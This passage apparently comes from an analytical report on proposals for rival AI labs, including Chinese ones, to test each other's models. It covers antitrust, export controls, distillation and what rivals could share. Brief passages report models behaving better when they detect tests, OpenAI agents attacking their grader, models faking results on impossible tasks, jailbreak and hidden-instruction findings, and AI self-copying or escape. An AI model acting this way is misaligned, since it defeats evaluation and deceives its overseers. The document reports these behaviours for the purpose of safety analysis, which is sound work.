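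Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public, because findings might reveal trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for technical details, but if the labs also control what reviewers can say about their conclusions, reviewers can no longer warn the public, and Musk's plan relies on the threat of such warnings.

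Two weeks is enough to run automated tests that a lab has already prepared. It is short for work that needs people, such as a trial of whether the model improves novices' performance on laboratory tasks, and it leaves little time to fix a fault and test again. The 2025 exercise took most of a summer from testing to publication, though the labs were doing it for the first time and had no deadline. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought shared tools would make later rounds easier. Reviewers could also continue testing after release, which helps with a closed model but comes too late for an open-weight one.

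Models also increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them than in ordinary use, which is a problem for any tester.

### Is it legal?

Testing a competitor's model is probably legal in the United States, but agreeing with competitors to hold a model back may not be. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as price-fixing, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A safety test that ends in a report does little harm to competition, but an agreement to delay better products does more because it makes customers wait for them.

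Four consumers have already filed a class action over an alleged agreement to slow down. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, in California on 18 September. They claim that the companies' coordination could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

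Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Public support for a similar idea falls short of an agreement to restrict output, which the plaintiffs will have to prove.

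Good intentions may not be enough of a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. An antitrust expert cites this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of unsigned opinions from November, and doubts that courts or agencies are allowed to excuse harm to competition because of a benefit such as safety.

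Musk's plan is easier to defend than Amodei's on this point because each rival gives its own opinion and the developer alone decides whether to release the model. The legal risk grows if the reviewers agree on a common verdict or if the labs promise in advance to obey it. An arbiter with the power to block a release would solve the problem of false alarms but create a legal problem, unless the government granted that power.

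In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, drafted an exemption that would let companies exchange information and help each other test for serious dangers without telling anyone first (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). These dangers include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and theft of a model. But companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), naming the danger and the scope of the restriction.

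The draft also deals with some abuses that Musk's plan invites. Companies would need internal controls to stop staff from using a competitor's information for other purposes, and they could not use the testing exemption to fix prices or organize a boycott. In court, a company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only for safety. With terms like these, labs could test each other more confidently, but a company that misused its access would lose the protection.

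Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill at one point earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By the autumn, the Trump administration was hostile to the idea. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That month the administration called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

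Critics outside the government were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they want the labs to hold structured talks about safety. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

Many of those experts wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies instead. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter" stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither stops private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing, but a favorable letter would make an agreement look less like a secret cartel. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that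 companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for testing. The labs could start by reviewing each other's models and leave the harder question of joint delays to the government.

### Government testers

The US and British governments already test frontier models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute. Neither agency sells a competing model, so a developer has less reason to fear that its work will be copied or delayed for profit than it would with a rival lab. Governments can also draw on secret knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that no company should have, so they can judge better than rival labs how much a model helps with such weapons.

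Rivals have the inside knowledge that Musk pointed to and far more computing power for large tests. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI suggested a useful division of labor, naming CAISI and the British institute as bodies that could help standardize testing. Common tests would make different labs' results comparable, but they should not replace each lab's own tests, or the reviewers would all have the same blind spots.

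In the United States, early government access depends largely on the companies' consent. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking them to voluntarily let the government look at unreleased models. OpenAI gave officials a preview of its plans and its models' abilities before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, but it called this a short-term step that it did not expect to become standard, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The government has pushed for access a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. That is at least twice as long as Musk proposed.

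The US process was also hard for outsiders to judge. In early September the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, although the big AI companies had read it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Large labs could prepare for tests that smaller competitors had to guess at. Musk's plan would similarly favor large labs if only the nine largest wrote the tests and saw the results.

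### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's July proposal would create the arbiter that Musk's plan lacks. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version funded by the industry could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and they would not have to work for a competitor.

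Labs would share their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted it running before the end of 2026. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. This goes well beyond Musk's proposal, and it raises the antitrust question again, because Congress gave the securities regulators their powers by law and a voluntary AI body would have no such legal backing.

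The idea gained support quickly. Hassabis said the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed with it. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it, as Musk did, and spoke of "avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". A week after the proposal, Kahn (2026) described its momentum in *A FINRA for AI* but asked whether it was a good idea.

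The testing might not work, partly because the industry would fund its own inspector. Labs that pay for this body and supply much of its expertise could push for tests they already pass, or for rules that only large companies can afford. Federal supervision is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if the supervisors understood the tests well enough to object.

The two proposals could work together. Rival labs would run their own tests during the 30 days and send their findings to the standards body, which would repeat any test that led to a warning and give a verdict. That would keep a variety of reviewers and weed out most false alarms. It would also make it harder for two labs to agree not to report each other's problems, since the body's own staff would be testing the same models.

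Companies and governments abroad would be less willing to accept a body under American supervision. ITPro finds it unclear why foreign AI companies would submit to US approval, and China had instead called for a global AI organization open to all countries.

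## What could American and Chinese labs share, and what stands in the way?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so OpenAI or Anthropic can download one on the day it comes out and test it for as long as they like without permission. Chinese labs can't do that with a new Claude or GPT model, so Musk's scheme would give them access they could not otherwise get. American labs would mostly gain the chance to test Chinese models a week or two before their public release.

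### Open models and closed ones

Early access to a Chinese model would still be valuable, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the developer can retrain the model or keep it closed.

The API access that Musk proposed is not enough for testing open-weight models. People who download a model can train it further and remove its refusals, so a reviewer needs to know how the model behaves after that training. Moonshot AI would have to give Anthropic the weights of a new Kimi model before release, or let Anthropic's staff retrain a copy on Moonshot's servers. Moonshot would be giving up much less than OpenAI would, because it would soon publish the weights anyway.

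Open weights also make cheating easier to detect. If a Chinese lab showed reviewers a safer model than the one it released, the reviewers could download the released model, repeat their tests and compare the answers. A Chinese lab testing GPT could not check this way, because OpenAI could change the model behind its API at any time.

Chinese labs would also take a risk by letting American labs test their models. Some US officials already wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models, and a public warning from OpenAI about a new Qwen model would give them another argument for a ban. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, would have to trust that OpenAI had issued the warning for safety reasons and not to win back customers.

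In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise against using safety talks to ask China to stop releasing open models altogether. Chinese companies rely on open models to spread their technology at home and abroad, so the Chinese government would see the request as an attempt to hold them back. The Trump administration also encourages American open models, which would make the request hard to justify.

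### The distillation dispute

On 8 September, six days before Musk's talk, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese labs of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", gray-market services that relay requests to get around American labs' regional limits. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

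The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, in which case their dates are wrong. The general accusation doesn't depend on this list. Chan (2026) notes in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations. Both companies can see the traffic on their own servers, but they also gain if Washington acts against their competitors.

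China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The US advisory also calls the technique legitimate, but the American complaint is about extracting restricted abilities in breach of the labs' terms of use. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't address those terms or the transfer stations. In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies and offered "constructive and professional discussions" about AI risks.

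The dispute makes cross-lab testing much harder to do well, though not illegal, because a safety review looks a lot like distillation. In both cases, a new account sends many unusual requests and someone stores the answers. The agencies advised American labs to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. A Chinese reviewer mistaken for a distiller would unknowingly be testing a deliberately worsened model. Anthropic could exempt the reviewer's account, but the reviewer would have to trust that it had done so.

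A limit on the number of tokens would reduce the risk of distillation for some tests. If a reviewer sends 50,000 questions and each exchange takes 2,000 tokens, the review uses 100 million tokens, well below the billions in the advisory. Tests of agents need far more. If 1,000 long tasks use two million tokens each, the review uses two billion, which is enough to be useful for distillation. So a strict limit would rule out the tests most likely to reveal behavior like the attack on Hugging Face.

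Musk wanted to give reviewers one or two weeks with a model, which could be enough time to copy something useful. The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and K3 was out by the end of July. If the accusation is correct, a few weeks with a competitor's model were enough for Moonshot to improve its own.

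### Who may use American models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules forbid the kind of access Musk wants to give Chinese labs. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from China since July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies that are more than half owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate. Since these are company policies, either lab could make an exception for safety reviews. But ABC News reports that both labs say protecting the American lead in AI is a matter of national security, which would make an exception awkward to defend.

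Anthropic has already refused at least one Chinese request for access to a model. In April 2026 it announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly but would give selected organizations access so they could repair their systems. The program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, with no Chinese organizations among them. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. They concede that Chinese institutions could use American models for defense, but think the subject is too politically toxic in Washington even to put on the agenda for talks.

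The US government can also block access to a model by order. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to comply. While the order was in force, Anthropic could not have let DeepSeek or a British researcher at Google DeepMind test either model.

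Miller (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a review. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Either way, a Chinese lab that joined Musk's scheme could suddenly lose access to an American model while testing it.

### American chip controls

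The chip export controls do not forbid a Chinese lab from testing an American model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from getting around them through data centers in third countries (BIS 2026).

Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data center now needs a license if they know that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule applies worldwide. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, reach that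 level, while labs train frontier models on tens of thousands. Linked data centers count as one, so a Chinese customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its work across them. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centers that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a license.

A reviewer who sends prompts and grades the answers needs far less computing power than this, so the rule still allows cross-lab testing. But it makes Chinese labs less willing to use their chips for it. DeepSeek is short of chips, and any it uses to grade Claude's answers are unavailable for training its own model. The rule also supports the Chinese complaint that Washington wants a monopoly on computing power.

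The same rule removed a possible legal obstacle by deleting a separate export category for the weights of certain AI models. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the regulation that contained it. American labs still have strong commercial reasons not to send their weights abroad.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of any safety talks, so that neither side can trade one for the other. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls but thinks they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Such controls would not legally prevent co-operation, but Chinese labs may wonder why they should help check American competitors' models while the US government is trying to slow Chinese labs down.

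### China's own export rules

China also restricts what its labs can send abroad, and has begun to tighten its rules. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. According to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft covers restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not access through APIs, websites and apps.

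*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that whether the export restrictions apply depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. An American lab that tests a Kimi model over an API receives the model's answers but not the technology behind them, so the draft would allow the access that Musk asked for.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that China's limits on exporting weights would apply to models with more than two trillion parameters. A company would automatically get a license if it published such a model or took part in joint research using foreign resources. A lab that wanted to give Anthropic the weights two weeks before publishing them might qualify either way, but the published explanations do not mention safety testing.

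Tests for hacking would be harder to exchange. The draft would ban the export of AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a license for techniques that use AI to find software flaws. A Chinese lab's best hacking tests could easily fall under one of these rules. A Chinese regulation from 2021 also bars people from sharing details of undisclosed software flaws with foreigners other than the software's maker. If DeepSeek found such a flaw while testing Claude's hacking skills, it could tell the software's maker but not Anthropic.

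*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defense or core government work. The ban would make it hardest for foreign labs to examine the Chinese systems whose failure could do the most damage.

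Some of this already applies. The commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies since 16 October to register before they sell the listed technologies to foreigners or license them for use abroad. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. The procedure has not stopped open releases so far, and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for such releases by 22 October.

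Overall, these rules restrict cross-lab testing without forbidding it, but Beijing has considered much stricter ones. In July, according to the Reuters report, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would have ruled out Musk's plan for those models and made them as closed to outsiders as American ones.

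### Ties to the military

A lab that works for its country's armed forces is a difficult partner for a foreign rival. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to its Entity List, saying the company had helped modernize China's military. American companies need a license to send a listed company any technology that the export rules cover, which could include unpublished test software.

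For labs not on the list, military ties mainly damage trust. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, so Anthropic would have to assume that anything a Chinese reviewer learned could reach the Chinese government. Chinese labs have similar reasons to worry about a reviewer with a Pentagon contract.

This is made worse because a good safety test finds weaknesses. If Chinese forces used Qwen and xAI found a way to make a Qwen model ignore its instructions, the Pentagon would want to know about it and would not want xAI to report it to Alibaba. As the two sides get better at testing each other's models, their findings become more useful for attacking those models.

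### What could the labs share without helping a rival?

Researchers have looked for forms of cooperation that carry less risk than access to models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four areas of work by asking whether cooperation could:

- advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere,
- help a rival catch up,
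- expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or
- give someone an opportunity for sabotage.

Bucknall and colleagues find fewer problems with research on verification and with shared protocols, meaning written standards and good practice, than with joint infrastructure and evaluations. Musk started with evaluations, in a particularly sensitive form because he wants labs to share their models as well as their tests. The researchers leave the benefits of each area to later research, so an exchange can rank well on their assessment and still achieve little.

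A tester has to get the best performance out of a model, so a lab that shares its best techniques for doing this can also teach its rival how to improve a model. For example, researchers found that the instruction "think step by step" made models much better at many tasks, and developers now build it into some of their products. Someone who wants to build a model with a dangerous ability can also use a test for that ability to measure their progress.

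The tests on Musk's list for help with biological or nuclear weapons contain sensitive knowledge, much of which governments would want to keep secret. Tests for deception mostly don't have this problem. For example, an impossible programming task can show whether a model fakes its results without revealing anything about weapons, and a Chinese lab could run it as easily as an American one. The main drawback of publishing such tests is that developers might train their models to pass them, so testers would need to keep writing new ones.

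Labs could also exchange tests instead of models, with each company running its rivals' tests on its own model. This removes most of the danger of distillation, because rivals see only the results. But the developer is then evaluating its own model again and could leave out the results it didn't like.

Verification is meant to solve this problem by checking a claim the developer has already made, whereas evaluations are used to discover something new about a model. Suppose Google says the Gemini model in use is the same one that passed a set of tests. Before the tests, Google could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's weights that would change if anyone altered a single parameter. An inspector could later watch a trusted machine in Google's data center compute the hash again. If the hashes match, the inspector knows the weights are the same without learning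 what they contain.

The hard part is building a machine that both sides can trust. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country could build a secret flaw into jointly developed verification tools and then pretend to comply. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Inspectors visiting a data center might also learn about its security. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar worry by allowing only certified cameras of a fixed resolution. But the equivalent methods for AI hardware are at an early stage, and current techniques are far from being able to prove how a large language model will behave.

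Incident reports could be useful much sooner. After reading how OpenAI's agents attacked the system that graded them, a Chinese lab could check its own agents for the same behavior, and OpenAI would not have to reveal anything about its training. Labs would first need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and whom to tell. They would also have to withhold details of any unfixed security hole. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the labs could exchange less urgent reports without waiting for it.

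Red lines are the easiest thing to agree on, but the least useful on their own. For example, both sides can accept that no model may copy itself to other computers without permission. To apply that rule, they also need a test of whether a model can do this, and a limit on how close it may come before its developer has to stop.

The table gives a rough comparison. The ratings are judgments, and they assume that the labs take ordinary precautions.

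| What the labs exchange | Usefulness for safety | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Low until there are tests for them | Almost nothing |
| Incident reports | High if other models are likely to have the same fault | Little, once the developer has closed any security hole |
| Tests for deception and similar behavior | High, because each lab can run them on its own models | A chance to train models to pass |
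| Tests for weapons and hacking | High | Dangerous knowledge and ways to draw out abilities |
| Access to unreleased models | Highest, because reviewers can follow up what surprises them | Answers for distillation and early knowledge of a product |

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similar list for governments. They want American and Chinese experts to exchange testing methods and ways to reduce risk for a few technical dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. Each side would act on what it learned for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. This avoids most arguments about cheating because neither side has promised anything. But it also gives up the main strength of Musk's plan, having someone outside the company look at the model.

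### What already exists

Chinese and American researchers already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in the field, although most American papers have no foreign co-authors. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, also worked together on the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which appeared in interim form in May 2024.

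Senior scientists from China and the West also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial conferences. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines against models that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers. These red lines cover both dangers Musk named at the summit, so the experts seem close to agreement on what to test for. At a later meeting in Venice they chose verification as a subject for joint work. But the participants don't speak for their governments or the companies that build the models.

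The Chinese company Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That December, a Chinese government think tank published voluntary safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies promised, among other things, to have teams test their models for safety risks. The two sets of commitments overlap enough that reviewers could at least start by asking whether a company had done what it promised, though neither set provides for a foreign rival to check.

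American testers haven't needed an agreement to examine Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing center, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the safest of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the agents' work.

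These large differences suggest that American reviewers could find serious faults in Chinese models. But CAISI tested the models after release, when DeepSeek could fix only future versions. It also checked how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. A US agency can reasonably study this, but it makes the evaluation look political to a Chinese reader. A joint scheme would need to leave out such tests.

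### Does sharing help a rival more than it helps safety?

Opponents of cooperation can make a strong case. The United States is ahead, so it has more to give away in any equal exchange. Safety work is also hard to separate from making better models. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, helps a model follow its developer's wishes and makes it more useful to customers. If American labs taught Chinese labs how to control powerful agents, Chinese companies and the Chinese military could deploy such agents sooner. Neither side can yet verify that the other keeps its promises. Under Amodei's plan, the American lead also provides extra time to work on safety, so giving part of it away would make a slowdown at home harder.

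The case for cooperating is that a disaster in China would not stay there. A swarm of agents that escaped from a lab in Hangzhou could attack computers in Ohio as easily as one that escaped in San Francisco. If each side expects the other to cut corners, both have a reason to skip slow tests, and even the winner of the race may end up with a model it can't control. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes analysts who fear that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff". Neither a lead of a few months nor export controls would protect against that.

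The Cold War offers a precedent for helping a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. America was ahead in this technology but shared it because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

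Much of the disagreement is about how often AI safety work resembles a lock for a warhead, which does not make the warhead more powerful. Better control over an agent may well make the agent more useful. Incident reports and most tests for deception are like the lock, but early access to the best closed models is not. The accusations against Moonshot, if true, suggest that even a short review could do serious harm.

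A lopsided exchange might therefore work better than the equal one Musk described. Chinese labs could let American labs test their open-weight models shortly before release, when the developers can still fix problems and have few secrets left to protect. In return, American labs could provide their tests for deception, prompt incident reports and the computing power for the reviews. Beijing might well object if only Chinese models underwent foreign inspection. American labs could partly address this by giving Chinese reviewers monitored access to their own models on the day of release, which would disadvantage them much less than giving access two weeks earlier.

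## How did the labs, Washington and Beijing respond?

Quartz reported on 15 September, the day after Musk's talk, that the rivals he named had not agreed to his proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still do not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected it, and no Chinese lab appears to have done so either.

Nearly all of the many reactions that month concerned Amodei's call for a slowdown or the idea of a deal with China. Press reports often conflated these. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list Musk among the executives who said AI development needed to slow down, although he had told the summit that he shared Amodei's view of the danger and was not endorsing a particular plan. Ruberry put Musk's proposal in the same sentence as a remark Altman had made three days before it.

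| Date in September | Who | Subject of the remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | A US-China agreement on AI |
| 13 and 14 | Donald Trump | The call for a slowdown |
| 14, hours before Musk's talk | Guo Jiakun, Chinese foreign ministry | The call for a slowdown, and China as a security risk |
| 13 to 15, at the summit | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Whether safety requires slowing down |
| 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Safety work with Anthropic and Google |
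| 15 | Scott Bessent, US Treasury secretary | Competition from Chinese open models |
| 15 | Cui Tiankai, former Chinese ambassador to the US | Dialogue between Beijing and Washington |
| By 24 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Cross-lab testing |
| 29 | Xie Feng, Chinese ambassador to the US | Openness and joint guardrails |

### What the companies said about testing

OpenAI's Lehane came closest to answering Musk on behalf of a lab. At a briefing in Washington the day after Musk's talk, he said it was better "to try to work together to prioritize safety" and compared the labs to airlines, according to Claims Journal. But OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so that work did not begin as a response to Musk. It also involved only three of the five American labs in Musk's proposal, and Lehane's reported remarks did not mention labs testing each other's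 unreleased models.

Microsoft, which was not on Musk's list, gave the only clear endorsement. Its AI chief, Suleyman, called cross-lab testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan took the quotation from a podcast's summary of other coverage, and it is unclear whether Suleyman meant Musk's version or the general idea. Suleyman had also told Fortune that "now's the time" for the top labs to coordinate on safety. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that he thought this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. That would not necessarily involve competitors testing each other's models.

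Microsoft would probably benefit from compulsory testing. Ehsan argues that banks, hospitals and governments would pay for models that outsiders had checked, and that a company of Microsoft's size could absorb the cost more easily than a small lab.

### Why the labs may have kept quiet

OpenAI and Anthropic had already drafted a smaller version of the idea, an agreement to test each other's released models, but dropped it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage that Ehsan quotes.

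Ehsan attributes this to the legal liability that Musk was counting on to make his plan work. Each written warning from a rival would be evidence against the first lab to join, while a lab that stayed out would have no such warnings on record. Ehsan concludes that cross-lab testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary, because only a rule that applies to every lab would remove this disadvantage of joining.

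This is guesswork about the abandoned deal but a good argument about Musk's plan, which has nothing to make anyone join. It may exaggerate how safe it is to stay out, since after a disaster, a company that had turned down an inspection would have to explain its refusal in court too.

The antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown pact gave the labs another reason to say little. It came four days after Musk's talk, and the plaintiffs relied mostly on the executives' own public statements. A company lawyer would probably have advised against announcing a new joint arrangement that week.

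According to 李, Musk responded to the fear of copying by saying that a tester who tried to distill a model or steal intellectual property would leave traces in the logs, which could be audited. He also suggested making the test tools open source. Logs would help somewhat, because a developer could see what questions a rival had sent and how many. But the logs wouldn't show what the rival later did with the answers on its own computers.

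His precedent was the American film industry, which set up its own rating system to keep the government from censoring films. That comparison fits Hassabis's standards body better than it fits labs testing each other's models, because a board run by the studios' trade association, not a rival studio, rates each film.

OpenAI and Anthropic were much quicker to accept independent evaluators. Both promised them employee-like access on the day Amodei's essay appeared. An evaluator such as METR has no competing product to improve with what it learns, but the company being examined sets the terms. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the commitments are firm and public. Musk's plan is better on this point because a developer could not pick a friendly examiner.

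Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful labs in one country, protected by an antitrust waiver, set the standards and the pace for everyone. Musk's plan meets part of this objection by including Chinese labs and letting each developer make its own release decisions. But Cohere would still be outside the group and get no early look at its competitors' models.

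### Altman's Nobel remark

Altman made his best-known remark about China before Amodei's essay and Musk's talk. On Friday 11 September, Fortune asked him whether slowing down for safety extended to the competition with China. He answered that a deal between Trump and Xi would earn them a joint Nobel Peace Prize and shouldn't be hard to reach (Ma 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). Trump has often said that he deserves the prize, so the remark was well suited to appeal to him.

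Altman thought each country feared that the other would get superintelligence first, and that either could lose control of its own AI in trying to prevent that. He wanted both countries to accept rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment "before anyone proceeds". Both governments, or an international body, would check that nobody broke the rules or pulled far ahead. He thought a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would probably not be enough.

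He also said the agreement would be "like a one-page document", a remark quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). One page is enough for a principle like the one the two governments agreed on in 2024, that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They had held no official AI talks since. The oversight Altman wants would take longer to negotiate, because inspectors need a reliable way to tell whether a lab is obeying the rules.

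Amodei was more cautious and ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by testing models for biological and cyber risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. He considered a full pause the hardest to achieve.

Before Musk's call, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both suggested that the United States and China agree on testing. They expected governments or an international body to arrange it, whereas Musk said nobody needed to convene the United Nations first. This suggests that their companies have stayed silent more because competitors would run the tests than because China would be included, although both companies still restrict Chinese access to their models.

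### Huang's engineering argument

At the same summit, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called AI safety primarily an engineering problem, according to 凤凰网. He thought the industry should focus on building the technology safely rather than simply slowing down. Nvidia designs the chips that most labs use to train their models, and Huang has repeatedly dismissed predictions of AI doom.

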